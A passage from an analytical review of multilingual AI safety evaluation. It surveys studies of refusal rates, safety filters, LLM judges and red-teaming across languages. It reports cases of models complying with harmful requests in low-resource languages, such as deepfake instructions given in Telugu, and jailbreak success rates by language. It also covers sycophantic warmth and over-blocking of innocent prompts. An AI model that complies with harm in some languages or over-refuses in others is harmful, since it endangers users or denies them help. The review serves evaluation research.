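The equation therefore did well even in a language that it had no data on. The prediction came from each model's robustness and each prompt's difficulty. The prompt-specific gap contributed nothing, because it can't be estimated for a language without responses. None of the simple alternatives used a prompt's average safety in the other nine languages, so it is unclear how much of the 0.875 requires item response theory. For a new family of models, the equation did worse than a lookup of how often the other families had responded safely to the same prompt in the same language.

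An AUC also measures only how well the predictions are ordered, so halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged. An evaluator could use the equation to guess which prompts are most dangerous in an untested language, but would still have to test the language to learn how often the model fails there.

Lior, Frostig and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Item Response Theory for Efficient and Meaningful Multilingual Evaluation*, use a similar approach to predict accuracy for combinations of question, model and language that are missing from the data. They fitted their method, Multilingual-IRT, to 25 models on MMLU-Pro-X, a set of exam questions in 29 languages. Like the Stanford equation, the method lets a question's difficulty and a model's ability vary by language. It also splits discrimination into one part for a question's content and another for its language, which partly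 addresses the problem that Dhar and colleagues found.

Lior and colleagues judged the predictions by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident wrong predictions most heavily. Predicting a 90% chance of a correct answer gives a penalty of 0.11 if the answer is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Their method's penalty was 11% to 16% lower than that of the best alternative based on plain accuracy scores. This improvement is useful but modest, and it concerns exam questions, not safety. They also used the fitted values to flag likely translation errors in all 28 non-English languages, while the simpler methods found them mostly in a few.

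These methods need many test-takers, and there are far fewer language models than students. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, ran 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. They found that the estimation tools fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and item values when there are few models or their abilities are not normally distributed. The Stanford study used one of these fast techniques, variational inference, on 16 models from five families. Its estimates barely changed when the team refitted them to half of the data, but this stability doesn't show that they are accurate.

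### One safety trait or several

If evaluators knew that a model's refusals all depend on one underlying trait, they could test a few kinds of harm in Yoruba and infer the rest. Factor analysis can check this by looking for a small number of hidden quantities that would explain which models do well on which items. On MultiJail, the Stanford team found one dominant factor, more than seven times as strong as the second. Models that refused one kind of harmful request tended to refuse the others. On XSafety, the first factor was 3.3 times as strong as the second, just above the team's threshold of 3.

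Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, reached a different answer with a broader set of tests. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The team collected responses from 192 models to eight benchmarks with more than 5,000 items, and 134 models had complete enough data for the factor analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities, and three explained 77%. The researchers called these three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

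The two results are partly compatible. MultiJail contains only prompts that its makers considered harmful, so it can't measure whether a model that refuses them is truthful or also refuses harmless questions. In the UK analysis, models that did well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful. An average over both kinds of benchmark can therefore stay level while a model becomes much stricter.

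But the difference in coverage doesn't explain everything. AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, fell under contextual harm with a health benchmark, not with the other refusal tests. Of the eight benchmarks, the researchers scored only these two by matching fixed strings of text, so the third factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names summarise statistical patterns and that they can't tell from their data whether there are two factors or three.

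Even a single set of harmful requests may measure more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined the responses of 81 language models to 398 requests from HarmBench, a widely used English benchmark. It compared statistical models of those responses by log loss (the cross-entropy penalty). The best model with one trait had a log loss of 0.322 on responses not used to fit it. Using three traits, one each for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, reduced the log loss to 0.258. Requests for copyrighted text, which *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* left out of its count, make up a quarter of the set.

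The Stanford finding of one main factor probably holds for short, direct requests like those in MultiJail. It only weakly supports the assumption that a model that refuses such requests in Yoruba will also handle long or ambiguous ones in that language. Neither the UK analysis nor the HarmBench study compared languages, so it is unknown whether the extra factors behave the same way outside English.

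### What happens inside the model

Statistical models use only a language model's responses. If the language model is open, researchers can also read its activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a prompt. Activations can help show whether an unsafe reply occurred because the model did not detect that the request was harmful, or because it detected the harm but did not refuse.

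In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 23 languages. The average refusal rate for harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Yoruba and Khmer. Rates in the low-resource group ranged from 28.8% for Qwen to 70.3% for Gemma. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed rare, at 9.8% in the low-resource group, so the models were still distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones to some extent.

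The researchers averaged the activations separately for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages defines a direction, and a prompt's position along it is its harmfulness score. Further experiments confirmed that this direction has a causal effect on refusal. When applied to the other languages, the same score usually ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused.

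However, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, which could explain the missing refusals. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a model refuses when the score exceeds 6. In English, harmful prompts score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, they score about 5 and −1. The score separates harmful from harmless prompts well in both languages, but in Khmer the model answers almost everything.

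The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Researchers can detect a difference between harmful and harmless prompts in a model's activations, but part of it may be a difference in topic, since harmful prompts mention weapons and drugs more often. Aziz and colleagues conclude only that a complete absence of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. They add that where harmful and harmless prompts are only weakly separated, a model may still have to learn better representations.

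Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, also compared activations, in Twi (a language of Ghana), Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They too took the difference between the average activations for harmful and safe prompts, first in English and then in each African language. Their main measure is how much of the English difference reappears in the other language:

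retained share = (English difference · other difference) / (English difference · English difference)

The dot stands for a product that is large when two lists of numbers point the same way, zero when they are unrelated and negative when they point in opposite directions. The results for literal translations were:

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
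| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama kept more than 10% of the English signal. Native speakers also rewrote the prompts to suit local culture and idiom, but this made little difference in most cases. The connection to English was already weak in the literal translations, so local idiom can't be the main reason for the weakness.

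In both studies, a harmful prompt in a low-resource language pushes these models towards refusal less strongly than the same prompt in English. Both suggest that the models encode something about the content but don't reliably connect it to refusal. The studies differ on how much of the signal found in high-resource languages remains in low-resource ones.

Part of that difference comes from the measures, because the same model can have a small retained share and a high AUC. Suppose harmful prompts score 10 units above harmless ones in English but only 1 unit above them in Twi, so the retained share is 10%. If the scores within each group of Twi prompts vary by only about 0.2, the AUC is still almost perfect.

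The negative values mean that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. This is harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who found AUCs well above chance in every language, because both studies cover Amharic and Swahili in Llama and Qwen 2.5. The studies used different prompts. Aziz and colleagues also pooled ten languages instead of relying on English, and they chose the layer that mattered most for refusal in each model, while Oppong and colleagues report their main results from the same layer in every model. Any of these differences could explain the conflict, and it would take a study with shared prompts and layers to find out. Oppong and colleagues did not analyse the models' replies, so a low retained share doesn't show that a model complied.

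These models all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the three that Aziz and colleagues tested date from 2024. The studies show how a safeguard can fail to carry over to another language, but they don't measure how often this happens in today's leading commercial models, whose activations outside researchers generally can't read.

### Reward models and safety filters

A weak connection between harm and refusal may come from training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model, a separate model that learns to predict which of two responses people would prefer. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026), a review of 207 studies, reports that reward models are 49% to 50% accurate in low-resource languages, which is no better than guessing.

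If the figure is typical, the main model learns almost nothing from feedback in those languages, and its safe behaviour there has to carry over from training in English and other well-resourced languages. This would fit what Aziz and colleagues found, because a model can learn in pretraining to recognise a harmful request without ever learning to refuse it in Khmer. But Gemma refused 70% of harmful prompts in the six low-resource languages, so either some safety training carries over or its reward signal was better than the review suggests. Lucas and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that safety training after pretraining is structurally ineffective in such languages.

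Many chatbots also have a safety filter, a separate model that reads the user's request or the draft reply and flags harmful content. An unsafe reply reaches the user only if both the main model and the filter fail. *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models* (Vajjala, 2025) tested five filters on four datasets covering 18 languages. Each filter's detection rate varied widely between languages. IBM's Granite Guardian models did best, but the smaller one flagged the English version of a question about robbing someone on the street and passed the Javanese and Korean versions as safe.

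The Granite filters also flagged too many safe prompts. The gap between their accuracy on safe and unsafe prompts was much larger in languages such as Swahili, Thai and Hindi, so people writing in those languages are more likely to have an innocent question blocked. Vajjala also found faults in the test data. For example, MultiJail labels "Who are the people getting married?" as harmful, so a filter that correctly allows it is marked wrong. The study ran mostly small filters on a laptop, so it provides little evidence about the larger ones that big companies run.

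A filter's overall accuracy can hide how many harmful requests it misses. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 classified 81% of requests correctly on a benchmark in 17 languages, but caught only 58% of the harmful ones. Its accuracy was higher because it did well on the many harmless requests. When it flagged a request as harmful, it was right 96% of the time. On a second multilingual benchmark, it caught 29% of harmful requests.

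Newer filters cover more languages, and some developers say theirs handle 119. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the multilingual training data for such filters is largely machine-translated from English. If a translator turns a harmful question about hot-wiring a car into one about warming it up, the filter would learn to treat a harmless question as dangerous.

Training a filter in the languages it will screen can nearly close the gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) trained one on English and ten Indian languages. On requests, the filter had an F1 score of 0.891 in English and an average of 0.879 in the other ten. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The filter's developers ran the tests themselves, and the result doesn't extend to languages outside the training set. *HaloGuard 1.0*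 (2026), which describes another multilingual filter, similarly argues that a high score in English can't certify a filter in languages where its developers never tested it.

The failure rates of the model and the filter multiply. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 2% of harmful requests in English and the filter misses 10% of those replies. Users then receive unsafe replies to 0.2% of harmful requests. If the figures in Swahili are 20% and 40%, the rate is 8%, which is 40 times as high, although the model fails only 10 times as often and the filter 4 times as often. If the Swahili filter were good, anyone who tested only the finished product would miss most of the model's failures.

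Researchers who test a commercial model through its public interface usually see only this combined result. As a partial check, the Stanford team that audited Grok counted the requests that the provider's system blocked outright. These made up less than 1% of requests in each of the four languages audited, so visible blocking can't explain why Grok looked safer in Bengali than in English.

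## Tests judged by native speakers and studies of chatbots in public use

Large experiments with translated requests usually rely on software to grade the responses, because few research teams can find readers for dozens of languages. A network of government AI institutes was able to use native speakers, who checked the prompts and judged the responses in an exercise that ran until about February 2025. The institutes compared these judgements with those of an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. Other researchers have studied conditions closer to everyday use by asking popular chatbots ordinary questions or analysing real conversations.

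### A joint test in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the exercise, which Singapore's AI Safety Institute led with partners from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The ten languages were English, Cantonese, Mandarin, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Swahili and Telugu, a language of southern India. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations.

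The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. The report calls them Model A and Model B and does not reveal which is which. The full set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). Some of the prompts were harmless. The main measure, the acceptability rate, is the share of responses that were relevant and did not enable harm.

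Human annotators put mean acceptability at 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. Every language scored above 80% on Model A and above 60% on Model B, and all were within about 10% to 15% of English. Vij and colleagues conclude that safeguards in other languages, including well-resourced ones such as Mandarin and Japanese, lag "slightly" behind those in English.

"Slightly" understates the upper end of that range. If a model gave acceptable responses 90% of the time in English and 77% of the time in another language, its rate of unacceptable responses would more than double, from 10% to 23%. Still, the gap is much smaller than the gap between English and Yoruba or Khmer in some experiments on small open models.

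The adversarial prompts produced the weakest results, with acceptability of only about 50% for at least one of the models in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japan's team found that attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%. South Korea's team counted 127 cases in which the models' responses differed between Korean and English. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29.

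The testers put the developer's instructions and the user's message in a single block of text, whereas a finished product would normally keep them separate. This makes it harder for a model to identify which instructions take priority, so the success rates may be higher than they would be in a finished product. The format doesn't explain the difference between languages, because the English prompts used it too.

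An average over the categories can conceal these differences. Overall, both models' acceptability in French was within about 1% of English, but both did 6 to 8 percentage points better in French on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points better in English on the adversarial prompts. The type of attack mattered even more. In French, the models handled over 90% of attacks that disguise forbidden words, but only about 20% of those that manipulate the format of the output.

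On privacy prompts, English unexpectedly did worse than other languages. Its acceptability rate was about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. These margins overstate the difference between English and a typical language, since the best of several scores is usually somewhat high by luck. Many of the privacy prompts also came from a Japanese dataset and asked about invented Japanese people. In one case, a model was asked in English about a pupil's exam results and responded by asking for more details, which the annotator marked as unacceptable, but it refused the same question in Telugu.

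The models often didn't reply in the language of the prompt. One of them answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English. Some of the model's English safeguards may have applied to those replies, in which case the Telugu score is a poor measure of how safely the model writes Telugu. Some of the Telugu text the models did produce was unreadable or irrelevant to the question. Canada's annotator marked much of this output as harmless because it contained nothing dangerous, but asked whether irrelevant answers might be more dangerous in real use than they seem.

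The languages also didn't all receive the same test. Canada's team tested Cantonese and Farsi without the adversarial prompts, the hardest category, so neither language's overall rate is comparable with the rate for Japanese. According to the report, its headline figures may exclude partly tested languages, but it doesn't list them.

Both models date from 2024. The results come from a single run in each language, although the institutes repeated some tests in English and Japanese and found the outcomes consistent enough. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi and Telugu had one each. The exercise is therefore better evidence about how to run such a test than about the safety of current models, which is how its organisers describe it.

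### When the LLM judge and native speakers disagree

The LLM judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The disagreement rate was between 6% and 9% in Farsi, French and Korean, and no more than 5% in the other four languages.

The most common reason was that a model gave a warning but still helped. One model refused when asked in English how to make a deepfake advert with a brand's spokesperson without permission. When asked in Telugu, it gave step-by-step instructions, followed by a short section on ethics. The judge accepted this response because of the ethics section.

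Some of the judge's errors were specific to one language. In Farsi, it missed refusals that didn't come at the start of the response. Farsi responses tended to explain first and refuse later, perhaps because a blunt refusal is impolite. In Swahili, the judge failed to recognise a refusal that began with the words for "Sorry, I can't".

Japan's team published full counts for one category of comparison. These are the verdicts on one model's responses to 400 Japanese prompts:

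| | Humans accept | Humans reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 319 | 40 | 359 |
| Judge rejects | 0 | 41 | 41 |
| Total | 319 | 81 | 400 |

The judge rated 359 of 400 responses acceptable (89.8%), while the human annotators accepted 319 (79.8%). The judge erred only by being too lenient, accepting about half of the responses that the annotators rejected. For the other model, it accepted 19 of the 30 responses that they rejected.

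How such errors affect a comparison between languages depends on their direction:

judge's rate = human rate + share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Human rate | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Language A | 80% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Language B | 90% | 0% | 10% | 80% |

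The judge's scores miss a real 10-point gap in Language A and show a false 10-point gap in Language B. The judge disagrees with the annotators on 10% of responses in both languages, so the disagreement rate alone doesn't show which way a comparison is wrong. Language A resembles the Japanese results. Kenya's team reported the opposite error in Swahili, where the judge marked some safe responses as unsafe, but the team gave no counts.

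The headline disagreement rates are also hard to interpret because the judge gave two labels, for whether a response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. France's team reports that the judge and humans agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases but disagreed about refusals in 8% of cases on two of the three datasets. Most of the 8.3% headline rate for French therefore seems to come from disagreements about refusals, which don't affect the acceptability rate.

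The human judgements also had weaknesses. Annotators could see which model had written a response and what the judge had decided, which may have influenced their verdicts and made the disagreement look smaller than it was. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second reading. French and English annotators reached different verdicts on similar responses about disabling copyright protection. Vij and colleagues estimate that over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in content, so up to a fifth may have come from the graders.

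Local law can also change whether a prompt is harmful. The Cantonese annotator judged responses from the standpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems expired in 2016. A prompt for the text of *The Waste Land*, meant to test copyright protection, was therefore harmless there.

The network tried to address some of these problems in its next exercise. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in English and eight other languages of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. The tests used two LLM judges instead of one, and annotators also recorded whether each output was comprehensible and in the right language. But the annotators could still consult the judges' verdicts.

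### Regional stereotypes in nine Asian countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence asked people from each participating country to decide what to look for, in order to find local harms that translated prompts miss. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes the event, held in late 2024. Fifty-four experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, tried to get four models to produce stereotypes about groups in their own societies.

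Before the event, each country's experts chose the kinds of bias that concerned them most. The Indian experts added caste to the organisers' list, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. Neither would be an obvious choice for someone writing a test in the United States.

The experts wrote as ordinary users rather than attackers, in one session in English and another in their regional language. They submitted 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them. In 86.1% of the accepted cases, a single prompt was enough. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly effective at drawing out biased responses.

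Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted cases and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker in the regional languages, but acknowledges that the testers' own language skills influenced the result. The percentages are shares of successful attempts, and calculating failure rates would also require the number of unsuccessful attempts in each language. If the testers had also written 69.4% of their prompts in regional languages, the failure rate would have been the same in those languages as in English.

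The challenge is therefore much better evidence that such stereotypes exist and are easy to elicit than of how much more common they are outside English. Annotators also rejected about 40% of the submissions, so even people trained in the subject often disagreed about what counts as a harmful stereotype. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second challenge, which tested simulated apps for leaks of confidential data and found that they protected data inconsistently across languages.

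### Election questions in English and Spanish

An audit of chatbots in public use tests something closer to the finished product. Auditors ask realistic questions, usually with web search on, and check the answers against the facts at the time. A benchmark with a fixed answer key can't easily do this because the right answers change.

For their audit *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni asked six chatbots in June 2026 about voting in the US midterm elections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), the nonprofit research group they work for, published the audit that September. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether the user can vote by mail, and five leading questions based on false or misleading claims. They asked each chatbot every question in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses.

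ISD's researchers first wrote a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources. A language model then checked the responses for possible errors, and seven analysts made the final decision. A correct answer counted as incomplete if an omission could lead to a missed deadline or a rejected ballot.

By that standard, 71% of the English responses and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete, a gap of 16 percentage points.

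| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Points lower in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | over 20 |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | over 20 |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 61% | over 20 |

The choice of chatbot mattered at least as much as the language. GPT-5.5's answers were accurate and complete 82% of the time in Spanish, a higher rate than four of the other models had in English. Gemini was close to GPT-5.5 in English but well behind it in Spanish, so an English-only test would have made the two look nearly equal.

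Incomplete or unclear responses accounted for about 64% of the gap between English and Spanish. The share of outdated or inaccurate responses also rose, from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. The Spanish responses typically got the basic answer right but left out a deadline or an exception. When asked whether a person could vote by mail, the chatbots gave a complete and accurate answer 42% of the time in Spanish, 35 percentage points less often than in English.

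The gap between English and Spanish nearly disappeared on the leading questions, where the chatbots refuted the claim in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the models had plenty of material to draw on because journalists and fact-checkers had already covered many of these claims at length. The models did worse in both languages when the claim was vaguer, and five of the six failed to refute one about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina. The gap may therefore be larger for new or local rumours.

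The wording of questions also affected the answers. In Utah, voters must write a four-digit identification number on a postal ballot, but officials can accept a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about postal voting, only 4 of 36 did. A benchmark with a separate question for each rule would overstate how helpful the models are to voters who don't know which rule to ask about.

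The cause of the Spanish gap is unclear. According to ISD, De la Fuente has suggested that the models are less precise in Spanish because they have fewer sources. The audit only partly supports this explanation, since the chatbots cited a similar mix of sources in both languages. Another possible cause raised in the audit is that the models sometimes don't search the web. Only a third of the answers to ordinary questions that had no citations were complete, and less than a tenth of those in Spanish were. On the leading questions, about one in six Spanish responses had no linked sources, compared with about 3% of English ones.

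The overall gap is too large to be due to sampling error, but the figures for single models are less certain because the researchers asked each question only once. GPT-5.5's drop of 7 points amounts to 11 answers out of 150, and repeating the test might give a noticeably different figure. The researchers also chose states with recent legal changes or disputes, where outdated answers are more likely than in the country as a whole. They queried five of the six models through developer interfaces, so the phone apps that voters use may behave differently.

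An earlier test gives some evidence that the problem is not new. Fortune (2024) reported that, before the 2024 election, two news organisations found incorrect information in more than half of the Spanish responses and 43% of the English ones. The two tests used different questions, models and grading, so they can't show whether the gap has narrowed.

### The Iran war and antisemitism in Persian

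In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, put eight questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, ten times each in both English and Persian. The ADL reports 800 responses, although this design produces only 640. *Lost in Translation: How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism* concludes that all four chatbots named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English.

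The ADL distinguishes between gaps in interpretation and gaps in knowledge. One question used a Persian adjective that means "Jewlike". In English, Gemini called the word antisemitic. In Persian, where the word is derogatory but common, Gemini usually discussed national interests and rarely mentioned antisemitism. The ADL suggests that a model trained on everyday Persian text is less likely to treat the word as needing comment.

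The gaps in knowledge are harder to attribute to culture. When asked in English whether Americans were dying for Israel in the war, Gemini named the war and mentioned American casualties. When asked in Persian, it described what American involvement in a future conflict might look like. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English responses and none in its Persian ones.

These findings about dates and links are the most convincing part of the study because they don't depend on tone. The comparison of tone is weaker because the researchers had Gemini translate the Persian responses into English before analysing them, and a native speaker checked only 20. Translation can easily make a firm statement sound hesitant, or the reverse. The ADL also published examples and themes instead of scores, so readers can't tell how often each failure occurred. The ADL's press release for the study, *AI Chatbots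 Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), quotes a senior ADL official who calls the gaps "systemic failures", but eight questions about one war and one form of prejudice are a narrow basis for that claim.

In ISD's election audit, by contrast, chatbots rejected false claims about as often in Spanish as in English. Persian has less digital text than Spanish, which may partly explain the difference. The tests also differed. The ADL could fault a response that denied Donald Trump is a "puppet for the Jews" if it hedged the denial or didn't identify the phrase as antisemitic. ISD would have counted a clear denial as a refutation, even if it didn't name the prejudice behind the claim.

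### Claude's values in 20 languages

In both audits, researchers chose the questions instead of using real conversations, so the audits can't show what Spanish or Persian speakers usually ask, how often a chatbot misleads them, or whether anyone missed a vote as a result. Developers can study their own users' conversations, which outside auditors generally can't see.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, analyses 309,815 conversations with three versions of Claude in the 20 languages most common on its website. All the conversations involved subjective tasks, such as advice on whether to take a new job. The sample has about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language, so English doesn't dominate it.

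A version of Claude read each conversation and marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, the response expressed. The researchers then looked for values that tend to occur together and summarised them as four axes. One axis runs from warmth to rigour, and another from deference to caution. A conversation's position on an axis depends on which values Claude expressed in it. The researchers adjusted statistically for the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.

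The languages differed most on the axis from warmth to rigour. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more likely to joke and to affirm the user's ideas, and the most rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might come away with different impressions of its quality.

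That example is hypothetical, because the study didn't send the same request in two languages. Statistical adjustment makes the conversations more comparable, but people who write in Hindi may still differ from people who write in Russian in ways that the task and topic labels don't capture. An experiment with translated prompts would test the effect of language more directly, but it might use questions that real users never ask.

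Another weakness, shared with LLM judges, is that the labelling model may be biased. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that this model belongs to the same family as the models under study, and that Anthropic tested for language bias in the labels but couldn't rule it out. If the labelling model treats ordinary politeness in Hindi as warmth, some of the measured difference between languages would come from the labels. The four axes also capture only about 15% of the variation that remains after the adjustments, so two languages with similar positions on all four could still differ in other ways.

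Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences or how much variation is desirable. A postal voting deadline is the same in Spanish as in English, so an answer that omits it is worse in either language. There is no similar standard for how encouraging a chatbot should be about a business plan in Hindi. Some of the extra warmth may be good manners, and some may be the tendency to agree with users that Shah and colleagues measured in smaller models. Anthropic suggests finding out what speakers of each language want, and asking users about their wellbeing and their trust in Claude.

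## Scores by language, subject and kind of task

A maths problem has the same answer in Hindi as in English, so accuracy is easier than tone to compare across languages, as long as models are tested on the same questions in every language. But the questions often differ, and so does the mix of subjects and tasks behind published scores.

### Accuracy in 63 languages

*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models, with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters, in 63 languages, using 15 benchmarks. Nine "understanding" benchmarks mostly test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, many of them from versions of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. The other six, the "reasoning" benchmarks, cover maths, common sense and reading comprehension.

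The researchers grouped the languages into five tiers by how well the web represents them, following a classification that Joshi and colleagues published in 2020. These are the average scores of the seven models:

| Tier | Understanding | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (least data) | 43.2% | 38.2% | 42.1% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 49.7% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 53.6% | 52.7% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 54.2% | 66.7% | 60.4% |
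| 5 (most data) | 68.0% | 71.4% | 69.6% |

The top tier's score is 1.9 times the bottom tier's for reasoning but only 1.6 times for understanding, so the paper's claim that scores nearly double in both groups is true only of reasoning. Ratios are a poor measure here because guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a guesser gets 25%, so a score of 43% is 18 points better than guessing and 68% is 43 points better.

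The overall column weights the two groups of tests differently across tiers. Its values imply that understanding tests had about 78% of the weight in the bottom tier and 53% in the top one. With equal weights, the bottom tier's overall score would drop from 42.1% to 40.7% and the top tier's would barely change, so the distortion is small.

Differences within each group of tests could matter more. Belebele, the reading comprehension test, covers 62 languages, while none of the other five reasoning tests covers more than 11. For many languages, the "reasoning" score is therefore only a reading comprehension score, but the table compares it with English scores that also include maths.

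Uppadhyay and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the scores within each benchmark before comparing the tiers. The average still rose at every step from tier 1 to tier 5, and all ten differences between pairs of tiers were statistically significant in both groups. The order of the tiers is therefore much more certain than the size of the gaps in the table.

The models also largely agreed about which languages were hard. Kendall's *W*, which is 0 when the models' rankings of the languages have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across the benchmarks, with a median of about 0.75. A buyer who finds one of these models weak in a language therefore has little reason to expect another to be strong in it. However, the seven models come from only four developers, and models from the same developer probably share training data, which would make them agree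 more.

### What accounts for the gap

To estimate the size of the gap without the distortion from different tests, the researchers split each score into parts:

score = baseline + benchmark effect + language effect + model effect + noise

The language effects had a standard deviation of 7.8 percentage points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. The team then added facts about each language to the equation, including its tier, script, family and grammatical distance from English, and measured how much of the variation between languages these facts accounted for:

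share explained = 1 − (remaining standard deviation)² / (original standard deviation)²

For understanding, the standard deviation fell from 7.8 to 3.5 points, so the share of variance removed is 1 − 3.5² / 7.8², or about 80%. The paper's own estimates are 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning, with wide uncertainty ranges (57% to 93% and 73% to 99%).

These shares may be somewhat too high. Some scripts and families probably have only one or two languages in the sample, so a term for one of these groups can capture whatever is peculiar to those languages. A separate method that predicted accuracy in languages it had not seen was off by about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning, which is accurate enough to decide which languages to test first but not to replace the tests.

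The strongest single predictor of a model's accuracy in a language was how similarly it processes that language and English. The researchers gave each model the same sentences in both languages and compared the activations in its middle layer. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with accuracy 6.5 points higher on understanding tasks and 9.4 points higher on reasoning tasks. This is only a correlation, so the cause is unclear. For example, processing Swahili like English may help a model answer in Swahili, or plenty of Swahili training text may produce both the similarity and the accuracy.

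Averaging over models can also hide differences between them. In the tokenizer results, the number of tokens per word had no clear effect on reasoning scores when averaged over the seven models. But the effect varied between models by about 6 points in either direction, so fragmented words seem to hurt some models a lot and others hardly at all. The link that Shah and colleagues found between fragmented words and sycophancy may also hold for only some models.

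After these adjustments, individual models still scored about 5 points higher or lower in particular languages than the equation predicted. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining data, which is plausible but hard to check because developers don't disclose that data.

I disagree with their conclusion that a gain in a low-resource language is probably not a "real improvement in multilingual capability" if it comes from factors such as better tokenization. A Khmer speaker gets more correct answers whatever the cause of the gain.

 

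### Comparing scores from different tests

Rescaling within each benchmark works when the researcher has all the scores. Most readers have only a table of averages, and each language's average may come from a different set of tests. In an invented example, the average model scores 80% in English on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. On either test, it would score 20 points lower in Language A than in English, and 10 points lower in Language B. If Language A has only the easy test and Language B only the hard one, the table shows 60% for Language A and 40% for Language B, even though the gap with English is larger in Language A.

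| Language | Tests available | Raw average | Expected average on both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Easy and hard | 65% | 65% |
| Language A | Easy | 60% | 45% |
| Language B | Hard | 40% | 55% |

The raw averages put Language A well ahead of Language B, although models serve Language B better.

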